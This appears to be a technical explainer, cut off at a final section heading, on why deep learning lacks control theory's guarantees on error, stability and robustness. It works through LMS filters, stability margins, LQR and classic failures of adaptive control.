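# Why deep learning has no equivalent of control theory's guarantees on error, stability and robustness

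## What do engineers want a theory of deep learning to tell them?

Control theory is the engineering mathematics of making a physical system, such as an aircraft, a motor or a chemical reactor, behave as intended despite disturbances. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that fits very large formulas, called neural networks, to examples. Some machines now use both. A car, for example, may detect pedestrians with a neural network and hold its speed with a conventional controller. Before the car moves, the controller's designers can often calculate how far the speed will stray from its setting, how sharply the controller can react before the speed starts to oscillate, and how steep a hill it can handle, but nobody can do a comparable calculation for the network.

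Solo (2019), an adaptive-filter researcher at the University of New South Wales, told a signal-processing conference that machine-learning researchers show little awareness of that older field, and that their algorithms reflect no training in dynamics or stability. *When Does Learning Work?*, by a control researcher at the University of Minnesota, describes much hand-tuning on each new task, and adds that most learning methods for control carry no guarantee of correct behaviour even once they work. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of attempts to combine control with machine learning, is more sympathetic to machine learning, but also lists verification and reliable deployment among the problems that the scale and opacity of modern learning methods create.

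*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, contrasts error rates in machine learning with the failure rates that safety-critical systems require. An error rate of 5 per cent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems in aircraft or reactors may need failure rates below one in a billion. The gap is very large, but the ratio between these rates is only a rough measure of it, because one is for mistakes per photograph and the other is for failures of a whole subsystem.

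### Loops, plants and filters

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, and the thermostat measures again. This cycle of measuring and correcting is a feedback loop. Control engineers call the system being controlled, here the room and its heater, the plant.

Feedback can also make matters worse. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, and turns it further. Half a minute later the water is scalding, and they overcorrect the other way. A strong correction combined with a delay can produce swings that grow instead of dying out, and a loop that does this is unstable. To predict whether a loop will be unstable, the engineer needs a model of the plant, meaning equations that relate its inputs to its outputs. In *Small World Models* (2026), Benjamin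 Recht, a Berkeley researcher in control and machine learning, describes the assumption that the plant is reasonably simple and reliable as the backbone of control engineering. Control engineers know that this is an assumption. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) begins with a warning from Karl Åström, one of the field's leading figures: "The cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given."

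An adaptive filter adjusts its own weights after each sample to reduce the error in its output. To cancel echo on a telephone line, for example, the filter computes a weighted sum of the last few hundred samples of the distant speaker's voice and subtracts it from the returning signal. It treats what remains as its error and changes each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that error smaller. The best-known rule for making these changes is least mean squares (LMS), which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff introduced in 1960.

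### Neural networks and their training

A neural network also multiplies inputs by weights and adds them up, but it does so in layers. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, write the step from one layer to the next as

z(k+1) = Σ(W(k) z(k)),

where z(k) is the list of numbers in layer k, W(k) is a table of weights, and Σ applies a simple function to each number separately. A common choice for that function replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. Without some such bend between the layers, the whole stack would collapse into a single weighted sum. The entries of all the tables are the network's parameters. Two neighbouring layers of a thousand numbers each already need a million of them, and large networks have billions.

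Training means choosing the parameters. The engineer collects examples, say photographs with the correct label attached, and defines a loss, a single number that grows with the network's mistakes on them. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and moves all parameters a little way downhill:

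new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient.

In practice, the computer estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, a variant called stochastic gradient descent. LMS is the same procedure applied to a single linear layer. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues recount that researchers in the 1980s noticed a close relationship between backpropagation, the standard way of computing the gradient in a network of many layers, and optimal control, the theory of steering a system so as to minimize a chosen quantity.

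Engineers care about how a network performs on data that played no part in training. Training error is measured on the examples used to fit the network, and test error on fresh examples held back for testing. If a network mislabels 1 per cent of its training photographs and 6 per cent of new ones from the same source, its generalisation gap is 5 percentage points. Traditional analysis relies on the shared source. It treats old and new data alike as independent random draws from one infinite population, as Recht and a co-author note in *On Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (2026).

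Large networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Fitting curves to ten measured points shows why this is a problem. A straight line has two parameters and will miss most of the points, and the size of the misses gives some idea of how noisy the measurements were. A polynomial with ten coefficients goes through all ten points, noise included. With eleven coefficients, infinitely many polynomials do so, and they can differ wildly between the points. All of them have zero training error, so we can't use it to choose among them. Likewise, the National Academies committee says that zero loss on a network's training data does not guarantee zero loss on new images, and that the statistical guarantees that do exist rest on assumptions that fail in practice.

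### Three predictions

Before deploying a network, an engineer wants to predict its error on new data. For a pedestrian detector, this means predicting how often it will miss someone on the roads where the car will drive. A single average may not be enough, since a detector with a low overall error can make most of its mistakes on wet nights.

The engineer would also like to know whether the process settles, and here the language causes trouble, because "the process" can be any of three things:

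- The training process. Do the parameter updates come to rest, or do they oscillate and diverge? This is training stability.
- The trained model's dependence on its training set. If someone replaces one example and trains again, does nearly the same model come out? Theorists call this algorithmic stability.
- A feedback loop that contains the model. When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes the road position, which changes the next camera image, which changes the next output. Do the vehicle's movements die down or grow?

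When a neural network steers a car, a control engineer ordinarily uses "stability" to describe the feedback loop that includes the car, although training the network is a dynamical process too. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out that stability in control engineering is always a property of a system that changes over time, whereas AI researchers also apply the word to static systems and use it mainly to mean insensitivity to changes in the data set. A draft standard from ISO/IEC, the international standards bodies, defines stability as unchanged output under specified perturbations of the input. Two engineers who agree that a model is stable may therefore mean different things. A network could meet the ISO/IEC definition and still drive a car off the road in slowly widening swerves.

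The remaining prediction is how much the output changes when the input is disturbed. The disturbance may be sensor noise, fog, a deliberate alteration, or a distribution shift, which means that the data met in use come from a different source than the training data. The National Academies report reproduces a photograph of a school bus that a network called AlexNet labelled correctly. After someone added a pattern too faint to see, AlexNet labelled it "ostrich". Training data can also be disturbed, for instance by wrong labels, and there the question overlaps with algorithmic stability.

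Success on one of these predictions is little evidence of success on the others. A detector that outputs "no pedestrian" for every picture is unaffected by noise, but it misses every pedestrian. Regulators therefore assess them separately. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, issued in March 2024, has separate objectives for limits on the generalisation gap, the stability of the learning algorithm when training data change, the stability of the trained model under small fluctuations such as sensor noise, and the model's robustness in adverse conditions such as snow. Theorists have divided the subject in a similar way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep learning theory, treats optimisation, generalisation and robustness as different branches with different weaknesses, and argues that a complete theory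 would have to explain how their results interact.

### The worst case and the average case

Even when engineers agree on which quantity to predict, they may want different kinds of statement about it. Recht explained the difference in *Machine learning in the wild*, an O'Reilly interview with Beyer (2015). Control engineers designing an autopilot start from the physics of how air passing over a wing creates lift. They treat turbulence as a black box instead of modelling it in detail. They assume it may push the aircraft in any way up to some limit, and design a controller that keeps the aircraft flying under any such push. Someone building a pedestrian detector has no physics of how people look, so they fit a model to a collection of, say, 15 million labelled images and count on errors averaging out over the collection.

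Recht's illustration is a sum of twenty numbers, each either +1 or −1. If an adversary picks the numbers, the sum can reach 20. If a fair coin picks them, the sum averages zero. Its typical size can be calculated from its square. Each of the twenty numbers times itself gives 1, while the products of different numbers are as often −1 as +1 and average zero. The squared sum therefore averages 20, which makes the typical size about 4.5, the square root of 20. The sum falls in the range from −4 to 4 roughly three times in four, and the chance that it is exactly 20 is one in 1,048,576.

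The advantage of averaging grows with the amount of data. For a million numbers, the worst sum is a million and the typical sum is about a thousand, so the error per number is 1 in the worst case and about 0.001 in the typical case. An engineer who judged methods only by their worst case would reject many that work. Recht's own example is HOGWILD!, which runs stochastic gradient descent on several processors at once. Programmers usually locked the shared parameters so that processors would not overwrite each other's work. A student, Feng Niu, switched the locks off in frustration and found that the program ran much faster. In the worst case the overwriting would have degraded the result, but it was more or less random and did little harm.

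Worst-case analysis has also revealed a failure in the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent in which each step carries over part of the previous one. People assumed that the method converged, but Recht and the control theorists Laurent Lessard and Andy Packard found cases in which it never does with standard settings. They then found settings with which it always converges.

Both kinds of reasoning rest on assumptions. The figure of 4.5 depends on the twenty numbers being independent. If they are a camera's errors in twenty successive frames, and fog pushes every frame wrong in the same direction, the sum is 20 whenever there is fog. The figure of 20 still holds in fog, but only if each number stays between −1 and 1, just as the autopilot's guarantee covers only turbulence within the stated limit. The two kinds of reasoning also don't match the two professions neatly. Much of the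 theory of adaptive filters concerns the average squared error, but Rupp (2015), in *Adaptive filters*, calls this the wrong measure of a filter's stability, because in safety-critical uses a filter can converge on average and still be unstable. Recht writes in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026) that optimal control gives a false sense of rigour, and that real robustness comes from engineering expertise, with years of simulation and pilot programmes.

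### Prediction and measurement

When the number becomes available also matters. A prediction made before training can use only the architecture, the training procedure, the amount of data and whatever is known about its source. This is the closest thing to a control designer's calculation, because it lets an engineer reject a bad design without building it. Statistical learning theory provides some predictions of this kind. Its limits on the generalisation gap tighten with more data and loosen with more complex models, but EASA observes that for large networks they are often too loose unless the amount of training data is unreasonable.

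Engineers can also make predictions after training, when the network's parameters are fixed and can be inspected. They can then try to calculate, for example, how much the output could change for a given change in the input. The result may come early enough to keep a bad network out of service, but too late to avoid the cost of training it. EASA considers formal methods of this kind promising for robustness, but so far limited to local evaluations around particular inputs.

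Finally, engineers can measure the finished network's error rate. If it makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 new photographs, they can estimate the rate at 5 per cent, plus or minus about 0.4 points, with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee holds for a network with any number of parameters, as long as the photographs are drawn independently from the source the network will meet in use. Rare failures require far more testing. Showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion independent trials without a failure. EASA also warns that if engineers alter the network in response to the results, the test set may no longer be valid and they may have to collect a new one.

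## What can be calculated in advance for a filter or a controller?

Before an LMS filter processes its first sample, its designer can use only a few averages of the input signal to calculate how quickly the filter will learn, how much error will remain and how large a step size it will tolerate. *On the Statistical Efficiency of LMS Algorithms* (Widrow, 2004) reports that almost every modem uses LMS to cancel echoes and correct line distortion, so these results apply to a lot of working equipment. Controller designers instead calculate how far a feedback loop can depart from its model before it becomes unstable.

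### How quickly an LMS filter learns

At sample k, the filter's output is the weighted sum w(k)ᵀx(k), where x(k) is the list of inputs and w(k) the list of weights. The error e(k) is the desired output minus this sum. In these symbols the LMS rule is

w(k+1) = w(k) + μ e(k) x(k).

The designer chooses the step size μ, a small positive number. Widrow's papers write 2μ where the rule above has μ, so a step size of 0.05 in those papers corresponds to 0.1 here. The formulas below use μ as it appears in the rule above.

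The relevant averages form a table called the input correlation matrix, R. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of inputs i and j, so the diagonal entries are the average powers of the individual inputs. Widrow, McCool and colleagues (1976) explain in *Stationary and Nonstationary Learning Characteristics of the LMS Adaptive Filter* that the mean squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, with a single lowest point. Let w* be the weights at that point and e*(k) the error the filter would still make with them. This error is uncorrelated with the inputs, because otherwise changing the weights could reduce the mean squared error further.

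Now let v(k) = w(k) − w* be the weight error. The filter's error is then e(k) = e*(k) − x(k)ᵀv(k), and putting this into the LMS rule gives

v(k+1) = v(k) − μ x(k)x(k)ᵀ v(k) + μ e*(k) x(k).

The next step is to average both sides. The last term averages to zero, since e* and the inputs are uncorrelated. In the middle term, x(k)x(k)ᵀ is the table of all products of the inputs at sample k, and its average is R. If the current inputs are independent of the current weights, the two averages simply multiply, and

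average of v(k+1) = (I − μR) × average of v(k),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged.

R has certain special directions, its eigenvectors, along which it does nothing but multiply by a number, the eigenvalue λ. Along each eigenvector, one update multiplies the average weight error by 1 − μλ. The error dies away if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The largest eigenvalue imposes the tightest limit, so the average weights converge to w* when

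0 < μ < 2/λ_max.

After k updates with step size μ, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is (1 − μλ)ᵏ times its starting value, which is close to exp(−μλk) for small steps. The error therefore falls to about 37 per cent of its starting value after about 1/(μλ) updates, which is called its time constant.

Suppose a filter has two inputs, each with average power 1, and the average of their product is 0.5. R then has 1s on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. R multiplies the weight error by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if both weights are too high by the same amount, and by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if one is too high and the other too low by the same amount. These are the two eigenvalues, and the step size μ must stay below 2/1.5, or about 1.33. With μ = 0.1, the factors per update are 0.85 and 0.95, and the time constants are about 7 and 20 updates. The inputs mostly move together, so the data carry much more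 information about the sum of the two weights than about their difference.

How much this slow direction matters depends on where the weights start. Flores and Widrow (2004), in *Assesment of the efficiency of the LMS algorithm based on spectral information*, compare LMS with an idealised relative, LMS/Newton, which uses R itself to make every direction learn at the same rate. Engineers can seldom build LMS/Newton, because they do not know R exactly, but it is a useful benchmark. Flores and Widrow add up the excess squared error of each method over a whole run and divide the total for LMS/Newton by the total for LMS. For small steps and a start far from w*, the ratio is approximately

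v(0)ᵀ R v(0) / (λ_avg × v(0)ᵀv(0)),

where λ_avg is the average eigenvalue. In the two-input example the ratio is 1.5 if both weights start with the same error, so LMS beats the benchmark, and 0.5 if they start with opposite errors. An engineer who knows roughly how the input's power is spread over frequencies, and how the unknown system responds to them, can estimate this ratio before building the filter.

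### The error that remains

The weights of an LMS filter never stay at w*. Even at w*, the term μ e*(k) x(k) keeps changing them, because each update uses the error in a single sample. Engineers measure the effect by the misadjustment, which is the steady-state excess mean squared error divided by the smallest mean squared error that any fixed weights could achieve.

For small steps, the misadjustment follows from a simple balance. Let E be that smallest error. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each update multiplies the variance of the weight error by about 1 − 2μλ and adds fresh noise of variance μ²λE. The variance stops changing when the 2μλ share that it loses equals the μ²λE that it gains, which happens at μE/2. Each direction contributes λ times this variance to the squared error. Since the eigenvalues add up to tr(R), the sum of R's diagonal entries, the total excess is μE tr(R)/2,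 and so

misadjustment ≈ μ tr(R)/2.

In the example tr(R) = 2, so μ = 0.1 gives a misadjustment of about 10 per cent. If the best fixed weights would leave a mean squared error of 4, the LMS filter settles at about 4.4. The squared error approaches that level with time constants of about 3 and 10 updates along the two eigenvectors, half those of the average weights. Halving the step size would halve the misadjustment to 5 per cent, but the filter would take twice as long to learn.

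For the same misadjustment, a filter with more weights adapts more slowly. An echo canceller with 200 weights and uncorrelated inputs of power 1 has tr(R) = 200, and needs μ = 0.001 to keep the misadjustment at 10 per cent. Its time constant is then 1,000 samples, or an eighth of a second at the usual telephone rate of 8,000 samples per second.

If the best weights drift, as they do when the echo path changes during a call, a small step also makes the filter lag behind them. Widrow and colleagues analysed a simple random drift and found that this lag adds a term to the misadjustment that is inversely proportional to the speed of adaptation. The total misadjustment is smallest when the noise and the lag contribute equally. Suppose that at μ = 0.1 the noise adds 10 per cent and the lag adds 2.5 per cent. At μ = 0.05 each adds 5 per cent, so the total falls from 12.5 to 10 per cent.

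Large steps need more care, because the average weights can converge while the individual weights swing ever more wildly around that average. For Gaussian inputs, whose values follow the bell curve, Flores and Widrow give the full equation for the variance, including the terms that the balance above leaves out. The variance certainly stays finite if

μ < 2/(3 tr(R)),

which is 0.33 in the example. Solving the full equation for these two inputs puts the actual limit at about 0.42, and the misadjustment at μ = 0.1 at about 13 per cent instead of 10. A designer who relied on the limit for the average weights, 1.33, might choose μ = 0.8 and build a filter whose mean squared error grows without limit. The stricter condition is also easier to use, since tr(R) is the total power of the inputs, which an engineer can measure without finding any eigenvalues.

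### What the formulas assume

These results assume that the statistics of the signals do not change, apart from the drift just described. They also assume that successive lists of inputs are independent of each other, which makes x(k) independent of w(k). The second assumption is false for the telephone filter. Its inputs are the most recent samples of one voice (an arrangement called a tapped delay line), so successive lists share all but one of their numbers.

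Florian (1986), in *Performance Analysis of the LMS Algorithm with a Tapped Delay Line*, worked out the two-weight case exactly, without the independence assumption. The average weights can then settle away from w*, and the mean squared error is clearly higher. Flores and Widrow nevertheless found that their formula closely matched simulations of delay lines. In one test, a filter with 16 weights imitated an unknown system, and the largest eigenvalue of R was 5,709 times the smallest. The formula predicted an efficiency ratio of 2.069, and the simulation gave 2.064. In another test, the filter corrected the distortion of a communication channel, a task in which LMS has a poor starting point. The predicted ratio was 0.137, and the simulation gave 0.132.

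An argument in Solo's conference talk helps explain why the formulas work so well in such cases. If μ is small, the weights hardly move during a few hundred samples, so the sum of their updates over that stretch depends almost entirely on time averages, whether or not neighbouring samples are independent. The averaged equation is stable under the familiar condition 0 < μλ_max < 2. The actual weights only hover around the averaged equation's resting point, so a complete proof needs what Solo calls a "Hovering Theorem" to connect the two. The argument supports the formulas for slow adaptation, but not for step sizes near the stability limit.

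### A guarantee without statistics

Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1993) found a different justification for LMS that needs no averages. In *LMS is H^∞ optimal*, they proved that LMS minimises the largest possible ratio of error energy to disturbance energy, where energy means a sum of squares over time. Control theorists call this worst-case measure H∞, pronounced "H infinity".

Suppose the desired signal comes from some true set of weights w° plus a disturbance n(k), which may be noise, modelling error or the work of an adversary. Let v(k) now be the difference between w(k) and w°, and let a(k) = x(k)ᵀv(k) be the prediction error, the difference between the filter's output and the undisturbed signal. The filter sees only e(k) = n(k) − a(k). Under the LMS rule, the squared length of the weight error becomes

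|v(k+1)|² = |v(k)|² + 2μ e(k)a(k) + μ² e(k)² |x(k)|².

If μ|x(k)|² is at most 1, the last term is at most μe(k)². Since 2ea + e² = (e + a)² − a² = n² − a², it follows that

|v(k+1)|² ≤ |v(k)|² + μ n(k)² − μ a(k)².

Adding up these inequalities over the whole run gives

total of a(k)² ≤ |v(0)|²/μ + total of n(k)².

The energy of the prediction errors therefore never exceeds the energy of the disturbances, counting the starting error |v(0)|²/μ as a disturbance. This holds if the step size μ stays below 1/|x(k)|² for every sample.

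LMS achieves a ratio of 1, the lowest that any filter predicting from past data can guarantee. In the worst case, the disturbances exactly hide the difference between the true system and the filter's starting weights. The filter would then observe no error and its weights would stay the same, so its prediction errors would be as large as the disturbances. If the energy of the inputs grows without limit, the starting error becomes negligible by comparison and the ratio approaches 1.

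The two-input example illustrates the guarantee if each input is always +1 or −1 and the two agree three times in four. R is then the same as before. Because |x(k)|² is always 2, μ must be below 0.5. With μ = 0.1, a starting weight error of squared length 0.5 and disturbances of total energy 20, the prediction errors have a total energy of at most 0.5/0.1 + 20 = 25, whatever the pattern of the disturbances. Gaussian inputs have no upper limit, so for them no fixed step size satisfies the condition on every sample. The statistical and worst-case results therefore differ in the signals they cover as well as in what they establish.

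*H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm* (1996), a longer paper by the same three authors, compares LMS with recursive least squares, which recomputes the best-fitting weights from all the data so far. Recursive least squares minimises the expected error under suitable statistical assumptions. With a single input of +1 or −1 and μ = 0.9, the worst-case ratio stayed at 1 for LMS, but exceeded 1 for recursive least squares and grew with the number of samples. With μ = 1.5, above the permitted limit of 1, both ratios exceeded 1 and LMS did far worse.

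Hassibi and colleagues acknowledge that a method designed for every conceivable disturbance is over-conservative, and that their worst disturbances are rather contrived. They also show that worst-case optimality can be easy to achieve. If the filter has access to the current desired signal when estimating its undisturbed value, it can simply output that signal, noise included. This filter is useless, but it also achieves a ratio of 1. Prediction from past data has no such trivial solution, so the result for LMS is more meaningful there. In *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath proved only a local version of the result for backpropagation.

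### How far can a feedback loop change?

With controllers, the difficulty is that the plant never exactly matches its model. Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, observe that designers rarely learn the range of inputs for which a model is accurate, since "there is no 'truth in modeling' law in systems theory". Designers therefore calculate how much model error the loop can tolerate and still be stable.

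Suppose a plant has three identical stages in a row, each of which lags about a second behind its input, roughly like heat passing through three metal plates. Each stage has the response 1/(s+1). A sine wave with a period of 3.6 seconds loses half its size in each stage and falls a sixth of a cycle behind. After all three stages, it is an eighth of its original size and half a cycle late, so it is upside down. The controller subtracts the measured output from the setting, and subtracting an upside-down wave reinforces the original. If the controller multiplies signals by 8, the wave comes back at full size and sustains itself forever, but if it multiplies them by 4, the wave comes back at half size and dies out.

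With the gain set to 4, the designer could double it before the loop became unstable, so the gain margin is 2. The phase margin is the corresponding allowance for delay. At the same gain, a slower wave with a period of 5.1 seconds returns at its original size but 153 degrees late, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. Another 27 degrees would turn it upside down, so the phase margin is 27 degrees. At this period, 27 degrees is an extra delay of 0.38 seconds, which a slow sensor or computer could add.

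Engineers can also combine both allowances in one number. They plot the size and delay of the returning wave at every frequency as a curve, the Nyquist plot, on which the point −1 represents a wave that returns upside down at full size. If the curve stays at least a distance a from that point, with a below 1, the loop remains stable when the gain changes by any factor between 1/(1+a) and 1/(1−a), or when the phase changes by less than 2 arcsin(a/2) in either direction. In the three-stage example, the curve comes within about 0.33 of the point, so the loop is guaranteed to tolerate gain factors from 0.75 to 1.5 or phase changes of up to 19 degrees. These limits are more cautious than the gain margin of 2 and the phase margin of 27 degrees because they depend only on the distance, not on the curve's shape.

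Military specifications for piloted aircraft, quoted by Lehtomaki and colleagues, required margins to allow for modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, ageing and maintenance mistakes. For aircraft with several feedback loops, the specifications called for varying one loop at a time while the others were held at their design values. But a change of speed or altitude alters the effect of all the control surfaces together. Lehtomaki and colleagues therefore replaced the distance from −1 with the smallest singular value of a matrix, which covers simultaneous changes. In one of their examples, a conventional reading of the plot suggested that the gain could rise without limit and that the phase margin was 106 degrees. Their calculation guaranteed stability only for gain factors between 0.93 and 1.08 and phase changes of up to 4.1 degrees. A small unmodelled connection between the loops was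 enough to make the system unstable.

### Stability without solving the equations

Margins of this kind apply to linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. For nonlinear systems, engineers often look for a Lyapunov function, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. This is a quantity, much like stored energy, that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else and always decreasing while the system moves. If such a function exists, the system must approach the resting point, so engineers can establish this without solving its equations of motion.

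Suppose a deviation x changes at the rate −x + x³, and the candidate function is V = x². V then changes at the rate 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every nonzero x between −1 and 1, so any deviation smaller than 1 in magnitude dies out. A deviation of 0.9 initially shrinks at a rate of 0.171, while a deviation of 1.1 initially grows at 0.231. V therefore gives both a proof of stability and a region of safe starting points. In the worst-case proof for LMS, |v(k)|² serves nearly the same purpose, since without disturbances it can never increase.

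For a linear plant, finding a Lyapunov function reduces to solving a set of linear equations. For a nonlinear plant, no general method exists, and failure to find a function does not show that the plant is unstable.

The small-gain theorem is useful when part of the loop is unknown. It applies to two stable systems that feed their outputs to each other. The loop is stable if the product of their worst-case energy gains is less than 1. Suppose that a well-understood part of a machine amplifies signals by at most 2, and that engineers know only that a vibration left out of their model returns at most 0.4 of what enters it. The product is 0.8. A disturbance of size 1 shrinks to at most 0.8 after one trip around the loop, 0.64 after two, and so on, so the total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. This holds even if the vibration is nonlinear or varies with time, as long as its gain doesn't exceed 0.4.

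Because the theorem is so general, its limits can be stricter than necessary. The three-stage plant passes very slow signals at full size and reduces all others, so its worst-case gain is 1. The small-gain theorem therefore guarantees stability only for controller gains below 1, although the true limit is 8. The theorem uses only the size of the signals, while the Nyquist plot also depends on their timing. Lehtomaki and colleagues prove a less restrictive test for linear loops, which compares the change in the plant with the Nyquist plot's distance from −1 at each frequency. They credit the basic work in this area to Michael Safonov, who generalised an approach of George Zames.

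### The margins of the linear-quadratic regulator

Designers usually choose a controller and then check its margins, but the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design, has guaranteed margins. It assumes that the plant is linear and that the controller can measure the plant's full state, meaning all the numbers, such as position and speed, needed to predict how the plant will respond to future inputs. The designer sets one penalty on squared deviations of the state and another on squared control effort. The regulator is the feedback rule that minimises the total penalty over time.

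In a simple case the state is a single number x, which grows at the rate x if left alone. The controller adds a correction u, so the rate becomes x + u. If the cost is qx² + u², where q is positive, the best rule is u = −kx, with

k = 1 + √(1 + q).

For q = 3 this gives k = 3, so x changes at the rate −2x and decays to zero. If the actuator delivers only a fraction g of the intended correction, the rate becomes (1 − 3g)x, and the loop remains stable as long as g is above one third. A designer who cares less about deviations chooses a smaller q. As q approaches zero, k approaches 2 and the critical fraction rises toward one half but never exceeds it. In this model, the loop also remains stable if the actuator delivers more than the intended correction, however much more.

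On the Nyquist plot, the curve's squared distance from −1 is 1 + q/(1 + ω²), where ω is the frequency, so it is at least 1 at every frequency. Rudolf Kalman proved that all regulators of this type with one control input keep a distance of at least 1. *Guaranteed gain and phase margins for LQR* derives the margins from this result. Because the curve cannot enter a circle of radius 1 around −1, the loop stays stable for any gain factor above one half, or for any phase change of less than 60 degrees. A designer who tunes a controller by hand can easily end up with poor margins or an unstable loop.

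For plants with several control inputs, Safonov and Athans showed that the same margins hold in all the loops at once. Lehtomaki and colleagues give a simpler proof and state that the penalty on control effort must not include products of different inputs. They construct an example to show that the gain margin can otherwise become arbitrarily small.

The limit of one half can also matter, because an actuator that fails or reaches the end of its range delivers less correction than the controller commands. Lehtomaki and colleagues report that their work grew out of a study of the Trident submarine's automatic depth control, in which one saturated actuator made the loop unstable. If the plant is stable by itself, designers can instead derive the feedback from a Lyapunov function. The loop then tolerates any reduction in gain, even to zero, and phase changes of up to 90 degrees.

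All these margins depend on measuring the full state, and they are no longer guaranteed when a filter has to estimate part of it. The guarantee also covers only the model, not the hardware. Motors, sensors and structures all add lags, so at high frequencies a physical plant's response falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the frequency. A Nyquist curve that falls this quickly must end up inside the forbidden circle, so no physical loop keeps the regulator's distance of 1 at every frequency.

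## How well did the classical guarantees hold up in practice?

Many controllers cannot measure the full state. A motor may have a sensor for its position but none for its speed, so the controller has to estimate the speed from noisy position readings. The usual tool, the Kalman filter, runs a model of the plant alongside the plant and corrects the model's state whenever its predicted measurement differs from the actual one. If the model is exact and the noise is Gaussian, a linear-quadratic regulator that acts on these estimates has the lowest average cost of any controller using the same measurements. In 1978 John Doyle, then at Honeywell, showed that this optimal controller does not always keep the regulator's margins, giving an example in which it has almost no margin.

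### An optimal controller with a margin of 1 per cent

Doyle's plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. They change at the rates

x₁ + x₂ + w for x₁, and x₂ + u + w for x₂,

where u is the control input and w is random noise of strength σ. The sensor measures only x₁, with noise of strength 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a larger q means a heavier penalty on deviations. The best rule is to set u to −f times the sum of the two estimates, while the filter corrects each estimate at a rate of d times the error in its predicted measurement. The two gains are

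f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Now suppose that the actuator delivers m times the commanded input, while the filter still assumes that m is 1. Deviations in the loop then grow or decay as exp(st), where s can be any root of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 − (m − 1)df] = 0.

If the last term is negative, one of the roots is a positive number and the loop is unstable. Stability therefore requires

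m < 1 + 1/(df).

For q = σ = 60, both gains are 10, so the limit on m is 1.01. An actuator that is 2 per cent too strong makes deviations grow by about 4 per cent per unit of time, and one that is a little over 7 per cent too weak also makes the loop unstable. If the controller could measure both state variables, the loop would stay stable under the same feedback rule for any m above 0.2. On the Nyquist plot, the curve for Doyle's loop starts only about 0.01 from the point −1, while the full-state regulator's curve stays at least 1 away.

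No choice of q and σ helps much. Even when both are close to zero, the limit is only 1.0625, and when both are 9,996 it is about 1.0001. Designers had often raised the penalty or the assumed noise, believing this made a loop less sensitive to errors, but in this example it makes the loop more sensitive. Doyle's result did not contradict Kalman's theorem, but it meant that designers who used a filter had to check the margins of each design, which they could still do before building anything. As a repair, Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious extra noise and accepting a slightly worse average error.

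### Gradient descent inside a feedback loop

Adaptive controllers, which change their own settings while they run, have a worse record. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) reviews several approaches that turned out to be unstable for reasons nobody had seen at first, and concludes that practitioners' distrust of the technology is warranted. One of these approaches is the MIT rule, which MIT engineers devised in the late 1950s.

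Suppose a designer knows how a plant responds except for its overall gain, which might change with an aircraft's speed. The controller multiplies each command by an adjustable number θ, and compares the plant's output with that of a model that responds as desired. The MIT rule changes θ at the rate

−γ × (plant output − model output) × model output,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. This is gradient descent on the squared difference between the outputs, and so a close relative of LMS.

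The three-stage plant from the previous section shows how the rule can fail. If the command is constant at R and the plant's true gain is 1, the rule is stable only when γR² is less than 8/9. With γ = 0.5, a command of 1 makes γR² 0.5, and θ settles. A command of 1.5 makes it 1.125, and θ swings ever more widely, even though the plant is the same. At the stability limit, θ would adapt with a time constant of about 1.1 seconds if the plant responded at once, but the plant lags by about 3 seconds, so the controller keeps correcting an error it has already removed, like the person in the shower.

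Anderson calls the rule's failures unpredictable, and for a long time they were. Theorists explained them in general only in the 1980s, using averaging arguments like those Solo applies to LMS. Engineers can use these arguments to check whether slow adaptation moves θ in the right direction.

### Bursting

Some adaptive controllers ran well for long periods, began to oscillate violently, and then settled without intervention, a behavior engineers call bursting. It occurs because holding the plant steady leaves the controller with too little information about how the plant behaves.

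Suppose a plant's next output is 0.5 times its present output plus 0.5 times its input. The controller does not know these two numbers, so it estimates them as a and b, and chooses the input that should bring the next output to 1. Once the output has settled at 1, the input is also 1, so any estimates with a + b = 1, such as 0.8 and 0.2, predict the data perfectly. Small disturbances can therefore shift the estimates along the line a + b = 1, and the shift produces no prediction error that would correct it.

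With the estimates at 0.8 and 0.2, the controller makes each deviation −1.5 times the previous one, so the output swings from side to side by a growing amount. The stability limit is at 0.75 and 0.25, where the factor is −1. The swings provide the information the estimator lacked, so the estimates soon return to 0.5 and 0.5, and the loop settles until the next burst.

For the steady signals, the correlation matrix R has eigenvalues of 2 and 0, and the estimates never improve along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. A condition called persistent excitation prevents this. It requires that, when the matrix is averaged over any interval of some fixed length, its smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number. An engineer can meet the condition by adding a small test signal to the command, but this disturbs the output that the controller is supposed to hold steady.

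### The Rohrs counterexample

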